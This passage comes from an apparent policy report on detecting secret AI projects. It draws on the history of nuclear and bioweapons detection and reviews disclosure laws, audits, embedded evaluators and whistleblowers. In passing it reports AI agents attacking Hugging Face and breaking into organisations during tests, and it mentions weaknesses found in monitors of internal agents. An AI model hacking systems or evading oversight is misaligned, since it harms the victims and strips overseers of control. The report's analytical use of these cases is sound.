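| Russia's banned medium-range missile | 2008 | 2013 | Mainly satellites and other remote monitoring | 5 years | The United States left the treaty in 2019 |

The average detection time is nearly six years and the median is five, but both figures depend on when each project is counted as starting. Iran began working on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 1985. Other governments found its Natanz plant about two years after work on the plant began, but took 17 years to expose the centrifuge programme.

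Even a friendly country can keep a large project secret for years. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes the historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr, who call the American discovery of Israel's nuclear site at Dimona "belated". It came more than five years after Israel had secretly committed itself to a nuclear programme, even though the United States had been especially eager to learn what Israel was doing.

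Wasil and colleagues count a warning as early if it comes before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor roughly meet this standard, because foreign governments found them before they were fully operating. All three were large plants that took years to build. Governments might get much less warning of a secret AI project that put its chips in an existing factory.

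### How yearly odds of detection add up

The formula for sampling an operator's records also works for intelligence. If other governments have a chance $p$ of finding a project in any one year, their chance of finding it within $n$ years is $1-(1-p)^n$, and finding it takes $1/p$ years on average. The nine programmes in the table ran for a total of 51 years before discovery, which implies a yearly chance of about 18%. An illustrative figure of 20% is therefore plausible, although nine cases are too few to estimate the chance well.

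| Yearly chance of discovery | Within 3 months | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 5% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% | 12% | 64% | 92% | 99% |

If governments had a 20% chance of detecting a secret project each year, they would probably find a ten-year project (an 89% chance) but probably miss a two-year one. To be as likely to find the two-year project, they would need a yearly chance of about 67%. By the simple formula given earlier for Plan A, a hidden project with 500,000 chips might need 14 years to reach superintelligence. At 20% a year, governments would have a 96% chance of finding it in that time, or about 40% if it needed 27 months.

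The time needed to respond lowers these odds. If governments need a year to act, they have to find a two-year project in its first year, and their chance of finding it in time falls from 36% to 20%. For a ten-year project, the chance falls only from 89% to 87%. A three-month project would finish before they could act.

These figures assume that every project is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of all secret projects have a 40% chance of discovery each year, while the other half are too well hidden to be found. The average chance in the first year is still 20%, but after ten years governments will have found only about half of the projects. Years of searching without success would then be weak evidence that a country had no secret project.

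The odds of detection may also change as technology improves. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, analysts can now compare commercial radar images of a site from different dates and find changes too small for the eye to notice, which would help them spot new construction. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, expects AI to make technical intelligence cheap, but also to flood the world with disinformation. It adds that security services might use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which would make it harder to run spies.

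*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a similar contest over nuclear weapons. In its model, AI steadily improves the technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, while detection improves in occasional steps. The paper concludes that detection may not be enough unless governments also control the enabling technologies. This result depends on the model's assumed growth rates, but it is a good reason not to treat 20% as constant.

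### Spies and defectors

Human sources exposed several of these programmes, including the ones detected fastest and slowest. Soviet intelligence learned much about the Manhattan Project from scientists who volunteered information. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. So did Ted Hall, who approached a Soviet representative in New York at 19. Hall argued that other countries would get the bomb anyway, so the Soviet Union ought to know about it. Getting the same design from two people reassured Soviet scientists that it wasn't an American trick.

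The Manhattan Project's managers could not be choosy about whom they hired, because they needed rare talent in the middle of a war. A secret AI project would face the same problem as long as it depended on a few hundred leading researchers. The Manhattan Project also left clues in public. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that British and American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin about it.

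The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the danger of relying too much on insiders to reveal secret projects. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, partly inside institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors who could check. Strong evidence came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected during a trip to Paris. Ken Alibek, a more senior official, followed in 1992.

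The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If it employed 30,000, they worked 480,000 person-years before Pasechnik left. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have one such defector every 480 years. The rate is too low for most countries, because few Soviet scientists could travel and many knew only a small part of the work. But the programme shows that a large staff doesn't guarantee a leak if the state controls its borders and punishes disloyalty severely. Laws protecting company whistleblowers would have made no difference in the Soviet Union.

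Taiwan was much less successful at hiding its programme. In the 1980s it ran a secret plutonium project alongside a research reactor that the IAEA inspected. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons*, the unfinished plutonium plant had a civilian cover story, and Taiwan was secretly simulating nuclear weapons and testing explosives. The deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute was working for the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, and American pressure soon ended the programme.

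International nuclear inspectors have relied heavily on intelligence agencies to find secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) identifies four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's ordinary procedures did not lead it to the hidden sites in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it investigated mainly because intelligence agencies had told it where to look, and in Iraq it had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War.

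### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Under the comprehensive agreements that states began to sign in the 1970s, IAEA inspectors originally checked nuclear material at declared sites but had little power to look for undeclared ones. Baker reports several explanations. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most countries could not build a complete nuclear industry on their own. They also thought governments would never accept inspectors who could go almost anywhere, and there were few good methods for finding hidden sites.

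After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings next to ones the IAEA inspected. Inspectors visited regularly and found nothing wrong with the declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to take uranium from an inspected reactor to build a bomb quickly. According to Baker, it dropped this plan because coalition bombing had accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed. After the war, inspectors with unusually broad powers photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a site they had asked to enter.

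The IAEA could fix part of the problem by using powers it already had under existing agreements but hadn't used. It started to demand plans for new facilities earlier, study satellite images, and test samples from inspected sites for traces of undeclared work. The rest required new legal authority, which governments approved in 1997 in a model agreement called the Additional Protocol.

A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may also ask to visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice. At some of these places, though, they must take environmental samples first and may look further only if the samples don't settle the question. A state can also say it is unable to give access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to help inspectors in some other way.

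Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". But the reform was slow and incomplete. The protocol came six years after the discovery in Iraq, and states could choose whether to join. By 2021, 132 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, but the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of them for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

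Baker finds no known major failure under the Additional Protocol, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the protocol has rarely been tested. Baker judges that Iran is the only country known to have pursued a nuclear weapons programme while applying it. Inspectors detected man-made uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian sites, though it isn't clear how long after the work took place.

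The record is better at declared sites. Baker knows of no state that has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site inspected under a comprehensive agreement. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection. In *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the National Academies also expected safeguards of this kind to detect diversion, and treated secret sites and hidden existing stocks as separate problems. Good inspections probably led cheats to build elsewhere. If so, better monitoring of declared data centres could make hidden ones more attractive, so an agreement would have to improve its search for hidden ones at the same time.

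The history of the protocol gives little reason to rely on safeguards that are strengthened only after a breach. Governments were able to learn from Iraq's programme before it produced a bomb because a war over Kuwait happened to interrupt it. Even if Iraq had built a bomb, they could still have strengthened inspections elsewhere. If a secret project built superintelligence, they might not be able to strengthen safeguards afterwards.

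Baker suggests setting up a limited system early that can expand its powers. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first nuclear arms treaties of the 1970s, but later accepted them for medium-range missiles and then for long-range ones. The IAEA also introduced changes faster when it already had the authority than when national parliaments had to ratify them. But governments can also use flexible rules to weaken a system, which worried the original negotiators.

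### After discovery

Inspectors caught North Korea cheating 14 years before it tested a bomb, but other governments failed to stop it. The IAEA's first inspections, in 1992, found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea then refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The country left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments knew enough to act but feared a war in which North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul.

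The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave little help in responding to breaches. Baker notes that it specifies no penalties. The IAEA can suspend a state's privileges and report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

Israel acted much faster against Syria. It obtained photographs of the reactor in early 2007 and bombed the building that September. The target was a single building in the desert, the reactor had not started, and Syria was too weak to risk a war. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, and by then Syria had cleared the site. If Israel had waited for an international finding, the reactor might have been running for years by then. Such a delay is a problem for any AI agreement that requires a council to confirm a breach before anyone acts.

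Taiwan also stopped quickly, because it depended on the United States for protection. Governments have had much less success in stopping great powers. After Pasechnik defected, the American and British governments raised the Soviet programme privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they did not want to weaken. Soviet officials let foreign experts visit some institutes in 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign experts.

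Russia's banned missile had a similar outcome. The United States first accused Russia of breaking the treaty about five years after development began and, as Baker notes, before the missile gave Russia a substantial strategic advantage. But it couldn't persuade Russia to give the missile up and eventually left the treaty. In both cases the violator was too strong to attack. An AI treaty between the United States and China would face the same problem.

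Iran's case shows that a response can last decades without settling the matter. After the world learned of the nuclear site at Natanz in 2002, Iran's rivals kept looking for ways to delay its nuclear programme. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, describes a series of killings of Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, alongside the Stuxnet cyberattack. Iran accepted limits in the 2015 agreement, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran stopped complying with parts of it a year later. A new wave of sabotage followed in 2020 and 2021, then air strikes in June 2025, 23 years after Natanz became known.

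Bombing can also make later secret work harder to detect. The Strategist's *Unintended consequence* warns that Iran might replace its large plants with small, dispersed ones, or use civilian sites such as universities. The Jerusalem Post reports that analysts saw rebuilding at a former Iranian weapons site after the June strikes but could not determine its purpose. Iraq turned to secret enrichment after an attack destroyed a publicly known reactor, though historians disagree about how far the attack caused this. Attacks on AI projects under mutual assured AI malfunction could likewise make later projects harder to find.

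It can be hard to tell what a protected site is for. *The Revelation of Fordow+10*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that dispersing enrichment plants and hardening them against attack is expensive and raises suspicion, but doesn't prove that a state is building a bomb. A government might similarly bury a data centre because it is doing forbidden work there or because it fears an attack on legal work.

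A state can also prepare for a breach without committing one. The Institute for Science and International Security argued that Iran was getting ready to produce a weapon "on-demand" rather than building one. A government might similarly gather chips and researchers for permitted work and begin the forbidden training run only when it was ready. Its rivals would have to respond during the preparations, when the evidence was weakest, or wait until little time was left.

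Governments can know that a secret weapons programme exists and still misjudge how far it has got. An analysis published by Good Authority finds that, since the 1960s, intelligence agencies have underestimated nuclear programmes ten times as often as they have overestimated them. The overestimate of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion was an exception. The agencies were also less accurate about larger and more complex programmes. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA still thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. If governments underestimate a secret AI project in the same way, they will think they have more time to respond than they do.

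### How well the comparison fits AI

The historical record leaves out undiscovered programmes. If three such programmes had each run for 20 years, the nine discoveries would have come from 111 years of secret work instead of 51, and the estimated yearly chance of detection would fall from 18% to 8%.

Baker gives two reasons to think few such programmes exist. States often build nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, so they want others to know when they succeed. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. South Africa, for example, announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. These reasons are less convincing for AI. A government that built superintelligence in secret might gain more by using it quietly than by announcing it, and a failed project might never become known.

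AI projects also leave less physical evidence than nuclear programmes. Work with uranium scatters particles that inspectors can find years later, and a global network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Training an AI system uses electricity and produces heat, but both stop when the chips are switched off. If a state removed the chips before an inspection, inspectors might find only an empty building with a large power supply.

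States already try to remove evidence of nuclear work. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* describes an Iranian building that had housed a chamber for testing high explosives. Iran spent several years cleaning up the site and had probably removed the chamber before Israel bombed the building in October 2024. AI chips would be easier to move than a nuclear plant and would leave no contamination.

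A large AI project needs a continuous supply of electricity and thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. The Soviet biological programme needed neither, and its laboratories could pass for medical ones. A project to build superintelligence with hundreds of thousands of chips might therefore be easier to find than secret biological weapons. The difference would be smaller if algorithms had improved a great deal or the state had set its chips aside before the agreement.

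Secret AI projects may also need far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 at its peak, though most of them didn't know what they were working on. If each employee of an AI project had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it to other governments in a given year, a project with 500 employees would have a 39% chance of being exposed that year. If AI systems did most of the research and the project had 50 employees, the chance would be 5%.

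Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical documents from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and it tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. The United States and Britain had tried to slow the Soviet programme by buying up the world's best uranium ore. Stolen information about the plutonium bomb weakened this effort by allowing the Soviet Union to use lower-grade ore. Leaked algorithms could weaken controls on AI chips in the same way.

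A spy inside a secret AI project might take the finished model. Any government with enough chips could start running the model almost immediately, so the spy's government might keep it and say nothing, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb designs. The discovery would then lead to a second secret project instead of stopping the first.

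## Whether a company could hide a project from its own government

An AI company could hide a project from its own government without building a secret site. It could use chips, buildings and electricity that the authorities already know about to develop its most capable system and put it to work before anyone outside heard of it. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and uses half of them to serve customers. If it switched to public models that gave equally good answers with 20% less computing, it would free 100,000 H100-equivalents for its own research. Customers would notice nothing, and satellite photographs and power records would look the same.

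Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI system only within its own organisation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cited growing evidence that companies already deployed systems internally, sometimes long before releasing them. It warned that companies might never release their best future systems, and concluded that no governance of internal deployment existed.

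If no law requires disclosure, a company that keeps a new model to itself is just protecting a trade secret. Disclosure laws therefore affect both what officials learn and whether a company does anything wrong by staying silent.

### Why a company might keep its progress quiet

The blog post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes how a company might go through an intelligence explosion without the public, or much of the government, knowing. Its author thinks this is somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about.

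A company might have several motives for keeping a project secret. Once AI systems can do research, a company may gain more by using its best model to build the next one than by selling access to it. Announcing rapid progress might lead competitors to race harder and foreign governments to try to steal the model. It might also lead the company's own government to slow the work down or nationalise the company.

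The usual objection is that hundreds of employees would know, and somebody would talk. The author replies that a few senior scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't leave the building, and that the company can read every message these workers send. The same systems could watch staff computers for signs of a leak. Employees on other projects might know little about the small team's work.

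This seems right about the number of people who would need to know, but it assumes that AI systems can already replace most of the research staff. A company would have to hide the earlier stages, when it still needed those staff, or start hiding the project only after they had moved to other work. One reviewer of the post also thought companies would respect their employees' wishes and be slow to reorganise around AI workers.

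Companies also depend on customers and investors. The author guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost between \$10 billion and \$100 billion, though estimates from \$70 million to \$2 trillion seem plausible. Investors usually want growing sales, which are hard to achieve with a secret product, but a company could keep selling weaker models while it used the best one internally. A stronger objection is that developers may need to learn from customers' use of an up-to-date model to improve it, in which case secrecy would slow the project.

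Foreign spies might discover the project too, which would reduce the benefit of hiding it. But, like the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, they would not necessarily tell the company's own government.

A commenter on the post thought competition would make an isolated breakthrough unlikely, and that if only one or two companies were capable of it, governments could focus on policing them. Governments would still have to find out what those companies were doing.

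### What 2026 showed about unreleased models

By 2026 there were clear exceptions to the post author's claim that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic's staff reported that an early version made them four times as productive on average. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web.

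OpenAI chose to reveal its model, but Mythos first became known because Anthropic accidentally left draft material in an unsecured data store, which Fortune reported on in March 2026. Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed and published detailed test results before releasing it. Both cases show that a company can have models well ahead of its public products, but not that any company has concealed a forbidden project.

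The incidents of 2026 are more worrying, because companies sometimes didn't know what their own systems were doing. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

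ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a series of admissions after the Hugging Face attack, including one that OpenAI's systems had hacked an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If he is right, the public had heard about only a small share of these incidents.

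Finding a secret project would probably take longer than these delays, which ranged from a week to several months. The victim of a break-in may notice it and complain, but a company that quietly trains a model and uses it for research harms nobody outside it at first, so no outsider has a reason to investigate.

### Laws that would reveal an internal project

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how American and European rules treat models that companies never release. They found that most of the rules grew out of product regulation, which assumes that a product puts people at risk only after its release. A model kept inside the company may never reach the point at which officials would normally examine it.

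| Rule | Does it cover models never released? | Who checks? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, if the company uses the model in the EU | The European Commission, largely from company documents | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through reports on the risks of internal use | State officials receive summaries but don't verify them | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in much the same way | State officials receive summaries but don't verify them | January 2027 |
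| White House accord | Yes, because it covers training | An auditor that each company hires | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The largest known training run used about 50 times as much compute, so the threshold covers any frontier model. But the notification only reveals that the model exists. A company with 100,000 H100s could reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in about three days, and might then spend months using the model for research.

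It is less clear whether the duty applies if the company never sells the model. The Act's main provision on general-purpose models refers to placing them on the market. But Kwon and Casper note that a model also counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and uses that system. Most internal models in Europe would probably meet this test, though its boundaries are untested. An American company that used its model only in the United States could argue that the Act did not apply.

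Even when the Act applies, the Commission may learn little. Developers have to submit detailed reports about models they put on the market, but for models they keep internal, the main document is a general description of the company's safety procedures. The company also decides whether a change to the model is large enough to require a new assessment.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use more directly. Large developers must assess whether their internal models could cause a catastrophe, including by evading human oversight, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They must review their assessments and safety measures before using a frontier model "extensively" internally. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could avoid this review by claiming that a growing research project was still an experiment.

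Quarterly reports may also come too late. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February. By March it might have very different abilities, even if the company judged each change too small to report. If a project began just after one report, the state might wait three months for the next. If officials then took two months to ask questions and act, the project would have run for five months. That might be enough time if AI-driven research moved as quickly as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* warns it could.

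Both laws also require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These rules would reveal accidents, but not a secret project that went according to plan.

The more basic weakness is that officials can't check the summaries, because they don't receive the underlying test results and neither law provides for an independent check. New York will at least require large developers to register with the state, so officials will know which companies to ask. But the register won't list each company's internal models, and the state's law applies only to models with some connection to New York.

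Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, but these don't begin until 2028, and Congress might change the rules before then. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require independent organisations to review frontier developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

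An earlier draft of the federal legislation was stricter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have inspected each large developer every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. Companies could have faced fines of up to \$1 million per violation per day. Auditors with this access could discover a project that a company had left out of its reports, while someone reading only a summary could not. But six months between inspections is a long time if research is accelerating.

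By 1 December the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The disclosure and audits would deal directly with the kind of internal project described here, but the bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and Congress had not passed the bill.

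Some bills would give officials strong powers that they might never know when to use. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the US Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know that the developer had a relevant model. The bill's ban on releasing unapproved models would not apply to a model that the company kept to itself.

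Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report more useful measures, including the share of their computing that goes to internal models, how long those models work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. In the example at the start of this section, the share of computing used internally would rise from 50% to 60%. An outsider who saw that increase could ask what the extra 100,000 H100-equivalents were doing. The company could still lie about the figure, so someone would have to check it against records of what the chips did.

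### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Each company agreed to monitor the abilities and behaviour of its models during training as well as after release. An internal team checks whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the results. Because the accord covers training, it should apply to models that the company never releases. But the accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

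The companies have since set some deadlines. After they met with officials on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

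Checking whether a company's controls work on known models is a different job from looking for unknown models. The accord would reveal a secret project only if the auditor could examine all the company's computing, and each company can negotiate what its auditor sees. A company that objected could also leave the accord, since it creates no legal duty. The accord may still make a project harder to hide, because the company would also have to deceive its auditor and its own board.

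### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outsiders "employee-like access" too. These evaluators could follow a model's development and talk to the people building it, while outside testers normally see only a model that is nearly finished.

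Anthropic has so far gone further. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can remove narrowly defined pieces of information, but METR may publicly object without revealing what was removed.

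There is already some evidence that such access helps. Charnock and colleagues describe how one METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

But METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. The design could matter a great deal, since a more efficient one might let a small project advance quickly. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a report and needs approval before it publishes anything.

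Some evaluators may also have reasons to avoid offending the company. Anthropic will directly pay its first announced evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. The two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. However, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

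OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations take part. Apollo Research studies whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers. METR examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire analyses models during training, and Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. According to ITPro, all four can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models when an assessment requires it.

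All of this helps find misbehaving models, but each assessor has a narrow assignment. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that assessors may ask OpenAI to approve more people, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

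Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. The shortfall is especially serious for secret projects because an evaluator assigned to one training run is unlikely to discover another, except perhaps through a remark in a corridor or a message between colleagues. OpenAI's rules restrict these informal sources the most.

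A company planning to deceive its evaluators could also behave well only on the projects they were allowed to see. To rule this out, evaluators would need a complete list of what every large group of chips was doing, and permission to investigate any entry they chose. Neither company has announced such an arrangement.

### Whether employees would raise the alarm

Employees can reveal a project that a company has kept from its auditors. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. It also requires large developers to let these staff report concerns anonymously within the company, and to update them monthly on the investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

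California's whistleblower protections seem better suited to a safety team than to other employees who might discover a secret project. An engineer who noticed that thousands of chips were missing from the usual schedule might not count as responsible for managing risk. A company could also leave its safety staff out of the project. An internal complaint achieves little if the executives who receive it are hiding the work.

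Employees may be reluctant to speak even when they have evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Such fear would make a leak less likely, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

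A warning without proof might not persuade anyone. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that people will dismiss a claim that an intelligence explosion has begun as more hype about AI. Commenters suggested that a company could spread false rumours so that people ignored the true one, and that a whistleblower would need internal messages or records of the model doing research. But a company might lawfully fire someone for copying internal records. A law could reduce this problem by letting any employee take evidence to a named official, and by protecting both the copying and the report.

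### Projects that the government allows

Most of these safeguards rely on the government wanting to know about a secret project. If officials approve one and agree to keep it quiet, the company has nothing to hide from them, and together they deceive the public, other parts of the government and foreign treaty partners. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that governments will press companies to use superintelligence for national security, and military projects are usually secret.

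Domestic rules would be a weak check on such a project. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes. Under the White House accord, the government could choose not to ask questions. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's AI task force, is also the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That position may help him discover a company's secret project, but he also oversees agencies that might want one of their own.

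State laws could provide a check somewhat independent of the federal government, because a company would still owe reports to California and New York even if federal officials approved of its work. The original FRONTIER Act would weaken this check by replacing state rules with federal ones. Evaluators at non-profits might also notice signs of a secret project, unless the government classified it and excluded them.

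Treaty partners could not rely on any of these people to tell them about a secret project. They would have to treat the company's data centres like the government's own and check for themselves what the chips were doing.

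## Whether safeguards can be ready before AI surpasses people

Treaty partners can't check what one another's data centres are doing until engineers have built the monitoring equipment and governments have agreed to allow it inside. MIRI's treaty and Plan A both need both steps to happen before AI systems can do most AI research themselves.

### How long the safeguards would take

The shortest estimate is one or two years, for Plan A's monitoring equipment. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he recently recommended grants to organisations working on this equipment. Harack and colleagues think that governments could verify rules for data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made", and allow five years for detailed rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that hardware that can resist a capable state would take two to five years.

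All these estimates count from the start of a serious, well-funded effort, which no government has announced. They also leave out the time needed to install the technology once it works. Security features built into new chips don't secure the chips already in use. If the world's stock grows from about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to Plan A's 200 million at the start of 2029, it will roughly double each year. If secure chips first went on sale at the start of 2028, inspectors would have to find some other way to monitor about 96 million H100-equivalents of older chips. If sales started a year later, they would have to monitor 200 million that way.

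Arms-control treaties have usually taken longer than this to negotiate and bring into force:

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | Total time | On-site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | 5 years | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 4½ years | Left to later agreements with the IAEA |
| SALT I (missile limits) | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | 3 years | None |
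| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | 17 years | Yes |
| INF (medium-range missiles) | 1981 | 1987 | 1988 | 6½ years | Yes |
| START I (long-range weapons) | 1982 | 1991 | 1994 | 12½ years | Yes |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1994 | 1996 | Not yet | – | Yes, once in force |
| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Under 2 years | Yes, adapted from START I |

The treaties whose negotiators had to invent a system of inspections took at least six and a half years. New START took only about 21 months, but its negotiators could adapt inspections that American and Russian officials had practised since the 1990s. The United States and China have never had a nuclear arms-control treaty of their own, so they would have much less to build on. New START also broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, as Astral Codex Ten notes.

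Frightened governments might move much faster than any of these examples. They could also save time by developing equipment while they negotiated. In that case the safeguard would be ready after

$$T_{\text{ready}} = \max(T_{\text{equipment}},\, T_{\text{treaty}}) + T_{\text{installation}}.$$

For instance, suppose the equipment took two years to develop, the treaty took 21 months and installation took another year. The whole system would take three years if work on the equipment and the treaty began at the same time. If governments signed the treaty before they paid anyone to develop the equipment, it would take four years and nine months.

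### When AI might do its own research

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, gives two median forecasts for an "automated coder", mid-2028 and mid-2030. An automated coder is roughly an AI system that could take over programming from a company's engineers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). That date is a company target, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI is trying to do than of how likely it is to succeed.

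*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later dates. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050. The median among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, was 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Very roughly, this means the experts saw a 40% chance that it would exist by 2050.

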